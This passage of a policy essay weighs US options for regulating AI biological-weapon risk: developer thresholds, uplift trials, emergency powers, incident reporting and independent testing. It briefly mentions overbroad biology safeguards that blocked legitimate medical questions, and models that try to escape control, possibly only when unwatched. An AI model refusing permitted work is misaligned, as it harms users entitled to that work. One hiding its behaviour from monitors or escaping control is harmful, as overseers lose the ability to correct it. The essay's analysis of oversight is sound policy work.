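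The physical barrier could also fall without novices becoming more skilful. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues cite other systems in which AI and robots grew cells about as well as people did. A person who used such machines, or paid a company that had them, would need less manual skill than the participants in Cambridge. Chan and colleagues also describe a later analysis that disputes how much tacit skill matters, on the grounds that newer models can accurately guide someone through recreating poliovirus. However, this does not show that a novice could follow the guidance.

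### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model that reaches the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model that reaches CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty.

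Anthropic reworded its higher threshold between those two reports, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. He expects developers to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Each revision may be sensible, but the practice makes a company's threshold an unreliable warning for the government. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model has crossed the threshold, because that judgment depends heavily on tests that people run by hand, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

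Other developers measure risk differently. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. The baseline was Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than the internet. This is a reasonable way to measure how much one more release adds to the danger, but if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

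Anthropic's view that its models are dangerous is compatible with the best laboratory trial, which found little effect. Anthropic's 2026 models are about a year newer than most of those in the trial, and the CB-1 definition concerns people with some technical training, who can ask better questions than a novice. Anthropic is also deciding how cautiously to treat a model, and it may reasonably make that decision before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous.

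### The "Bio Mythos" argument

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biology will follow the same pattern as cybersecurity, where Mythos caught Washington unprepared and officials later improvised a response to Fable. SecureBio expects a future model to develop dangerous biological capabilities. Officials would be even less prepared for this, because they would not have agreed in advance on what counts as dangerous. SecureBio therefore wants the government to support independent testing, standard measures and access controls before that happens.

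Cybersecurity is a fair comparison as far as warning signs go. Experts had predicted for years that models would learn to hack, and officials were still surprised. On SecureBio's tests, models' biological ability has risen along with their hacking ability.

But SecureBio also writes that dangerous biological capability will probably emerge along a spectrum rather than at a clear line. If so, there may never be a "moment". With hacking, developers can test a model on real software, so they can get evidence quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a new model, a conclusion it had reached the previous night. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment in biology, which would mean asking novices to make a pandemic virus. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes and written plans, and people can always dispute how much those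 prove.

A reader commenting on SecureBio's post asked how anyone would show that a higher index score means a non-expert would be more dangerous in a real laboratory. The trial in Cambridge suggests that scores alone can't show this. SecureBio develops tests of this kind, so it has some interest in governments relying on them.

A fairly clear warning has already come, which is a bigger problem for the argument. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* stated that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The administration's main AI policy that summer still concentrated on hacking. Better tests would help officials who want to act on such a warning, but wouldn't make officials want to act.

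### Why an attack might not give much warning

Biological weapons are hard to make, so failed attacks may come before a successful one. Failures have been common, but they can go unrecognised. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. The authorities learned that the spray was anthrax only after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later.

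Even a successful biological attack can be mistaken for an accidental outbreak. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers' poor hygiene. About a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his followers, investigators established that the contamination was deliberate.

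Sensors might catch an airborne release sooner. The government's BioWatch programme tries to detect biological agents in the air of American cities. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), it has often reacted to natural microbes, and the false alarms have undermined trust in it.

An AI company could notice an attempt earlier, from what a customer asks. This is an advantage over the 1990s, and it could produce a warning before anyone is hurt. But a company can't see how people use a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers. A suspicious conversation also doesn't prove there is a plot, since vaccine researchers ask about dangerous viruses too.

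Both historical cases suggest that the first attack would not be enormous. The cult in Tokyo had money and trained scientists and still failed, and the attack in Oregon killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Neither anthrax nor most toxins spread from person to person, so an attack with them would harm only the people directly exposed and might serve as a warning. But a contagious pathogen could infect people in several countries before anyone knew it was unusual, though most attempts to make one would probably fail or produce something that spreads poorly.

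Safeguards could make the first attack less likely to be a small one. Anton Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that good safeguards will stop careless amateurs but leave some openings for determined groups, so the first people to succeed may be capable and well resourced. Chan and colleagues' review gives this some support, noting that lone actors mainly gain information, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn that information into something usable. Safeguards would still be worth having because they reduce the number of attacks, but the remaining attacks could be worse on average.

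### What waiting costs

The danger of waiting depends on how likely a serious attack is each year and how long the delay lasts. Suppose the yearly chance is λ and stays the same. The chance of getting through L years without an attack is then about $e^{-\lambda L}$, so the chance of at least one is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda L}$$

If regulation is delayed by eight years, roughly what OSHA took to write an average safety standard, an event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about an 8% chance of happening during the delay. With a 5% yearly chance, that rises to about 33%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

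It would be a mistake to blame the whole of that chance on the delay, since a rule wouldn't prevent every attack. If it halved the yearly chance, the difference would look like this:

| Yearly chance (illustrative) | Chance over 8 years without the rule | Chance over 8 years with the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 3.8 points |
| 5% | 33.0% | 18.1% | 14.8 points |

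The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant. If the yearly chance began at 1% and doubled every two years as models improved, the chance over eight years would be about 26% instead of 8%. Better vaccines and screening could instead lower the danger.

None of this shows that acting early is right, because by waiting the government might learn that the danger is small or that a different rule would work better. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attack would cost $1 trillion and that a rule costing $2 billion a year would halve the chance of one. If the yearly chance is 1%, the rule saves an expected $5 billion a year, for a net gain of $3 billion. If the chance is only 0.1%, the rule saves an expected $0.5 billion a year, for a net loss of $1.5 billion. Suppose also that officials think the two cases are equally likely.

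On average the rule gains $0.75 billion a year, or $7.5 billion over ten years if nobody can repeal it. Suppose a one-year study would reveal which case is true. Officials who waited for it would adopt the rule only if the danger was real, and they could expect to gain $13.5 billion over the remaining nine years, so waiting would be better. If the study took eight years, the expected gain would fall to $3 billion, and acting at once would be better. With these numbers, waiting is better if the study takes less than five years.

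The result changes if officials can drop the rule easily. They could adopt it now, run the one-year study and keep the rule only if the danger turned out to be real, at an expected cost of $14.25 billion. So waiting makes the most sense when a rule is costly and hard to undo and good evidence is coming, and the least sense when the rule is cheap and officials can revise it.

Officials also have to learn from something other than an attack. In the more dangerous case above, if they waited for an attack to settle the question, they would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an answer. An attack that did settle it would cost $1 trillion.

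Researchers can learn a good deal in a year, as the Cambridge trial shows, but their findings go out of date. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in June 2025, one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A government that waits for firm evidence about current models may only ever have evidence about older ones.

A downloadable model also can't be recalled after its release while the research catches up. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards by training it further. This has happened with Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the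 Covid virus that evade immunity.

### The case against early rules

People who oppose early regulation can point to a prediction that went wrong. In 2023 prominent scientists and executives warned that chatbots could soon make biological attacks much easier, and some experts called for a ban on open-source language models. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the experts later changed their minds. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that the models of the time didn't increase the risk of a biological attack, and OpenAI had found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. If Congress had banned open models in 2023, researchers and small companies would have lost useful tools because of a danger that the best studies didn't find.

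Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, examined those studies and found even less reason for alarm than there had seemed to be. In an influential MIT exercise, students used chatbots to research pandemic pathogens, but nobody tested how well they would have done with a search engine. RAND and OpenAI made that comparison and found no statistically significant difference. Peppin and colleagues also stress that after getting information, an attacker still has to get materials and then make, test and release the pathogen. Some estimates suggest that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to do the hard parts.

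Early rules could also hold back medicine. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Users who asked about their symptoms or lab results often got answers from a less capable model. By August 2026 the company had reduced these interruptions by about 85%, but it acknowledged that professionals still couldn't use the public model for drug development. Anthropic took about two months to correct the worst problems with its own overly broad safeguard. If a federal agency had written the same safeguard into a rule, the correction might have taken years. Patients who miss out on a drug because of slower research are also much harder to identify than the victims of an attack.

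This is a strong case, and later evidence has left some of it standing:

| Study | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, 2023 | About a dozen | Finding information | No comparison made |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Planning an attack on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written biology tasks | Mild improvement, not significant |
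| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Difficult computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | No significant difference in finishing |

Peppin and colleagues' point about the later steps has held up well in the laboratory trial, and Chan and colleagues still concluded in September 2026 that AI mainly helps with digital work. The claim that chatbots add little beyond what a search engine provides has not held up, at least for difficult problems. ITIF treated the question as more settled than its sources did. RAND wrote about the "current generation" of models, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology began its similar conclusion with "At this time". Both conclusions were about models that are now several generations old.

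How much a rule would hinder medicine depends on what it covers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate and that only a narrow slice needs protection. Anthropic has had trouble identifying that slice, because developing a treatment can require the same knowledge as causing the disease. A partial answer is to check the user instead of the question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a programme through which biomedical organisations can apply to use the less restricted model. This helps established laboratories more than a new company or a student with an unusual idea.

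ITIF's own recommendation weakens the general case for waiting. It wanted the government to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. DNA synthesis screening is such a rule, and it would be useful even if AI added nothing to the danger. Congress could therefore be justified in waiting for better evidence, such as better laboratory trials, before it regulates AI models, but it has little reason to wait on screening.

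### Whether to rely on a warning shot

Leicht thinks that people who want stronger AI rules should not rely on a warning shot to make Congress act. Some of them assume it would, and a few even hope for one. He argues that near misses rarely make the news, so little would change if a cautious seller refused an AI agent's order for a pathogen. If an outbreak occurred, investigators might take years to connect it with AI, and by then the public would have lost interest. A different AI scandal, perhaps over a faked video, might also come first and prompt laws that do nothing about biology. Once politicians had taken sides over those laws, a second shock would have less effect.

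The long argument over Covid's origin and the poorly targeted response to the laboratory accidents of 2014 support part of Leicht's argument. But Leicht goes too far about near misses. Larry Wayne Harris's order of plague bacteria hurt nobody and still led to a law. It helped that anyone could understand what Harris had done and that a terrorism bill was already moving through Congress.

The Option Space, a newsletter, looked at which disasters had led to international agreements. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, governments completed two binding conventions on nuclear emergencies within about five months. Fallout had crossed borders, everyone knew where it came from, and an international agency with the right experts already existed. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. These are a few well-known cases chosen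 after the fact, so they can't establish how often warnings work, but they suggest that the same kind of disaster can have very different results depending on what governments have already prepared. A biological attack would probably cross borders, but its source might stay uncertain for years.

Others think the United States may act without a disaster. Concern about AI grew quickly in 2026 without one, and Mythos led to an executive order within two months. Politicians also have a personal reason to act, since a bad enough pandemic would threaten them and their families, much as a nuclear war would. The United States and other governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one.

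Covid threatened members of Congress along with everyone else, which is a reason to doubt that personal danger is enough. Another problem with the nuclear comparison is that governments responded to the idea of the bomb mainly by racing to build it. Still, the events of 2026 show that a convincing demonstration can get officials to act before anyone dies. For biology, the closest safe equivalent might be a trial in which novices with a current model succeed at making a harmless virus far more often than novices without one. It is uncertain whether officials would respond to that as they did to Mythos, because the trial would pose no immediate threat to banks or power companies.

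## Arrangements that let government act earlier

As of December 2026, officials had no statute designed for acting on the result if a trial showed that novices could make a virus with AI's help. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, proposes "radical optionality" for this kind of problem. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later, because building them takes years. Five arrangements could provide part of this capacity. Most need an act of Congress, so their supporters would have to get past the usual veto points before an emergency instead of during one.

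### Emergency powers created in advance

The FDA normally approves a drug or vaccine only after long trials show it is safe and effective. After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials worried that a useful treatment might still be unapproved when the next attack came. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 created a faster route, the Emergency Use Authorization.

First, a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The health secretary then declares that the situation justifies the emergency use of a type of product. Finally, the FDA can authorise a particular product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work, its benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. The FDA can revoke the authorisation if the evidence changes.

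The health secretary took the first two steps towards emergency authorisation of Covid-19 tests on 4 February 2020, under existing law. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its vaccine on 20 November, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. Ordinary approval came the following August, so the emergency power probably brought the vaccine to the public about eight months sooner.

The FDA also made mistakes with this power. In March 2020 it authorised, on weak evidence, hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug the president had promoted, and revoked the authorisation in June. The emergency rules also slowed testing at first. Hospital laboratories could usually develop their own tests without asking the FDA, but after the declaration they needed its authorisation. The government's early test kits were faulty, and the FDA didn't relax the requirement until 29 February.

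Drug companies had little reason to oppose a law that let them sell products sooner, but AI developers would have more reason to oppose an emergency power to stop their models. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version of such a power. Under the U.S. House text, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could begin without notice if the danger were urgent enough. The secretary could then issue a 90-day order with written findings, and could renew it only with new findings. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

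The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this means officials would have to show that the risk exists now, not that someone is about to attack. Under that reading, they could use the power against biological risks, where they would rarely know about a particular plot. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

People who fear executive overreach can point to the Fable episode. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) says that the Commerce Department "strong-armed" the company, which agreed to work with the government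 on releasing future models as well.

But officials did all this without a law meant for the purpose, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent overreach. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) also argues that future AI risks will be harder to handle by improvising. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

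But its protections might not have helped Anthropic much in June. Commerce lifted the Fable controls after 18 days, while under the proposal a developer could wait a month for the result of a hearing and usually couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one. A developer could also ask for the order to be canceled and get an answer within 14 days, but the request would go to the secretary, who issued the order.

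Anthropic (2026) lists some tighter limits on an agency's power in its proposals for regulation. The agency might have to sue the developer, with temporary restrictions available in urgent cases. It might also be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment. These limits would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but officials who learned of a danger from secret intelligence might have to wait for an evaluator to agree.

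The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order AI models shut down, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would have to keep a working way to shut their models down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for not having one, and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. California was considering an emergency power too. As Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out, it is easier to authorise a shutdown than to say what evidence should trigger one. A shutdown order also would not stop people from running a model they had already downloaded.

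### Rules that start at a measured threshold

Congress can also write a rule that applies once a measurement reaches a set level. It did this for banks in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis. As a bank's capital (its cushion against losses) shrinks, regulators must impose stricter measures. If capital falls to 2% of assets, they must generally take the bank over within 90 days. Congress wanted to stop regulators from delaying in the hope that a failing bank would recover. More than 400 banks still failed between 2008 and 2011. The rule has worked less well than its supporters hoped, because a bank's reported capital often looks adequate until shortly before it fails.

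Such a rule still needs a statute, but the statute may be easier to pass because legislators don't have to agree on how dangerous the technology is. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever help people make weapons has less reason to oppose a rule that takes effect only if it does.

LawAI suggests a trigger based on the cost of compliance. In its example, a ban on exporting AI models with risky capabilities would begin only after the commerce secretary found that software could identify those models reliably. To qualify, the software could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of risky ones, and cost at most $10,000 per check. Supporters of regulation would accept a delay, and opponents would accept that the rule was coming. LawAI acknowledges that nothing in its example forces the secretary to make the finding, so an administration that disliked the rule could delay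 the rule for years.

A trigger based on biological capability would be harder to design. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above a set line on a biology test. Over several years, developers release 110 models. Ten would really help an attacker and 100 wouldn't, but nobody knows which are which. Congress could choose a low line or a high one:

| Line | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed (false negatives) | Harmless models flagged (false positives) |
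|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| High | 6 | 4 | 2 |

With the low line, 10 of the 18 flagged models are harmless, and developers could fairly complain that most of the test's flags are wrong. But the high line would flag eight fewer harmless models and miss two more dangerous ones, so the low line is better if missing a dangerous model does more than four times as much damage as restricting a harmless one. That seems likely if the danger is an epidemic and the restriction is a few months of extra safeguards.

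In practice, nobody could fill in this table or check whether a biology test met LawAI's 1% standard, because the experiment needed to do either would be too dangerous to run.

The law would also have to specify whether the average score or the best score counts. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes a trial in which people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. A score of 80% was supposed to mean that the model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. One participant scored 91%, but the average was below 80%, so only a rule based on the best score would have applied. One capable attacker is enough to cause a disaster, which favors using the best score, but that score also depends more on luck and on how many people take part.

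A company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities has a reason to want a low score. A model that could answer 90% of the questions correctly but refused 35% of them would score about 59%. The company could also lower the score without lying, by giving participants too little time or leaving out useful tools. Volkswagen went further and installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Having outsiders run the test with the model's safeguards turned off would help.

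Most AI proposals use computing power instead, because it is easier to measure. Such thresholds go out of date, however. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then something that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as many in three years. The proposals differ in who could correct this, according to their texts and to accounts in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*:

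| Proposal | Training threshold | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The Commerce Department, but only upwards |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The energy secretary, if Congress approves |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth more than $100 million | The Department of Homeland Security, every year |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | An agency would review it at least once a year |

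The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to choose a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, but Commerce could never lower it to cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. This restriction protects small companies from officials who might want to regulate everyone, but it also lets the threshold become outdated. The Kill Switch Act has a similar but less obvious problem because $100 million buys more computing every year, though annual updates could fix it.

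### Reporting incidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report things that went wrong to NASA, because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which can punish them. NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system has collected more than two million reports. The agencies didn't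 need a new statute to create it, but they did so only after a disaster.

The system would be hard to copy for AI. An anonymous report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so competitors could often guess whose model had escaped. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing crashes, while engineers who report their employer may lose their jobs. That risk is one reason to protect whistleblowers by law, as Anthropic and others propose.

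A voluntary system may therefore not get enough reports. At an event in August 2026, after the summer's break-ins, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory reporting, with a power to investigate serious incidents. That would need a statute, and a lot would depend on its definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes the same point about the definitions in European law, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents".

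The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's June framework would allow 15 days and require reports of a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Under that rule, Anthropic might not have had to report the four incidents it disclosed that summer.

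Neither definition fits biological misuse well. If a company caught a customer planning an attack with its model and closed the account, neither definition would clearly require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model followed the customer's instructions. Yet biosecurity officials would want to hear about this kind of near miss more than any other. If a DNA supplier also reported a suspicious order from the same person, an office that received both reports could connect them.

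A fall in the number of reports could also be misleading. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that reports would fall if a developer stopped a model from trying to escape, but also if the developer accidentally taught it to try only when nobody is watching.

### Independent testing with guaranteed access

Under Executive Order 14409, the government already tests some models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper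 also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

These changes would not require Congress to act, because the centers already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities. But the order's tests concern hacking, and developers can decline to take part. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, predicts that voluntary cooperation will become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open. It recommends that the White House science office and CAISI prepare a plan for mandatory testing in case that happens. Carrying it out would probably still require a new law.

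Stan reported that Senator Klobuchar said any Senate deal must make developers work with government experts to test their models. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The largest developers would have to give them timely access to records, staff and systems, and the verifiers would report to the government at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then use the bill's emergency power.

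The developer would choose its own verifier, so it would have an incentive to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for the agency that would give their mortgage securities the best rating. Anthropic calls the AI version "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which weakens their incentive to be thorough.

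Another worry is that large developers would capture the system. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this worry by requiring outside verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This spares start-ups the expense, but it also exempts smaller companies that have dangerous models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tighter control of models could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while distracting from defenses that work against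 any attacker.

Biological design tools need a different arrangement because the FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models. It would exclude a specialised DNA model no matter how much computing power was used to train it. CSIS wants CAISI to test the most advanced design tools, including noncommercial ones, and warns that the administration had proposed cutting CAISI's budget. Testers should also check what a tool can do after further training, because that training can undo its safeguards.

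Many design tools come from universities, so the government could, without waiting for Congress, require testing before release as a condition of research funding. It would first have to decide what to test for. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* says the government has issued no guidance on which biological risks matter most.

### Bills drafted before a crisis

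Anyone can draft a bill before a disaster, and a bill that is ready can pass quickly after one. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. The Act also illustrates the risk that people will prepare measures that a crisis doesn't justify.

Egan and colleagues recommend that agencies plan for particular AI emergencies, rehearse their responses with companies, and set up a way to review what went wrong in each incident. A plan might specify which agency would investigate a suspected AI-assisted outbreak, what records it would need from developers, and which existing powers it could use on the first day.

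A drafted bill still has to get through Congress, as supporters of DNA screening know, but Congress can remove some of the obstacles in advance. After the Cold War, Congress needed to close military bases, but members fought to protect the ones in their own districts. A 1990 law had an independent commission draw up a list of closures, which took effect if the president approved it and Congress didn't reject it as a whole. An AI law could similarly guarantee a vote on a prepared measure within 30 days of an official finding of danger. Congress would have to pass that law first, but members might agree more easily to hold a vote than to adopt the measure itself.

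Expiry dates are another way to make a bill easier to accept. The AI Risk Evaluation Act's testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Romano favors such dates because lawmakers will know more by then, but renewal depends on the politics of the time. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 when it failed to renew them. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency, not to information sharing itself, have held up the long-term renewal of a law that lets companies share information about hacking threats.

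It therefore matters which provisions expire, because whoever wants to renew one has to find 60 votes in the Senate. That burden falls on supporters of model testing if the duty to test expires, and on AI companies if the ban on state AI laws expires, as it would under the June 2026 House draft. Emergency orders should expire quickly, because officials may issue them before they have much evidence. Duties to test and report produce that evidence, so there is a better case for keeping them in force and requiring regular reviews.
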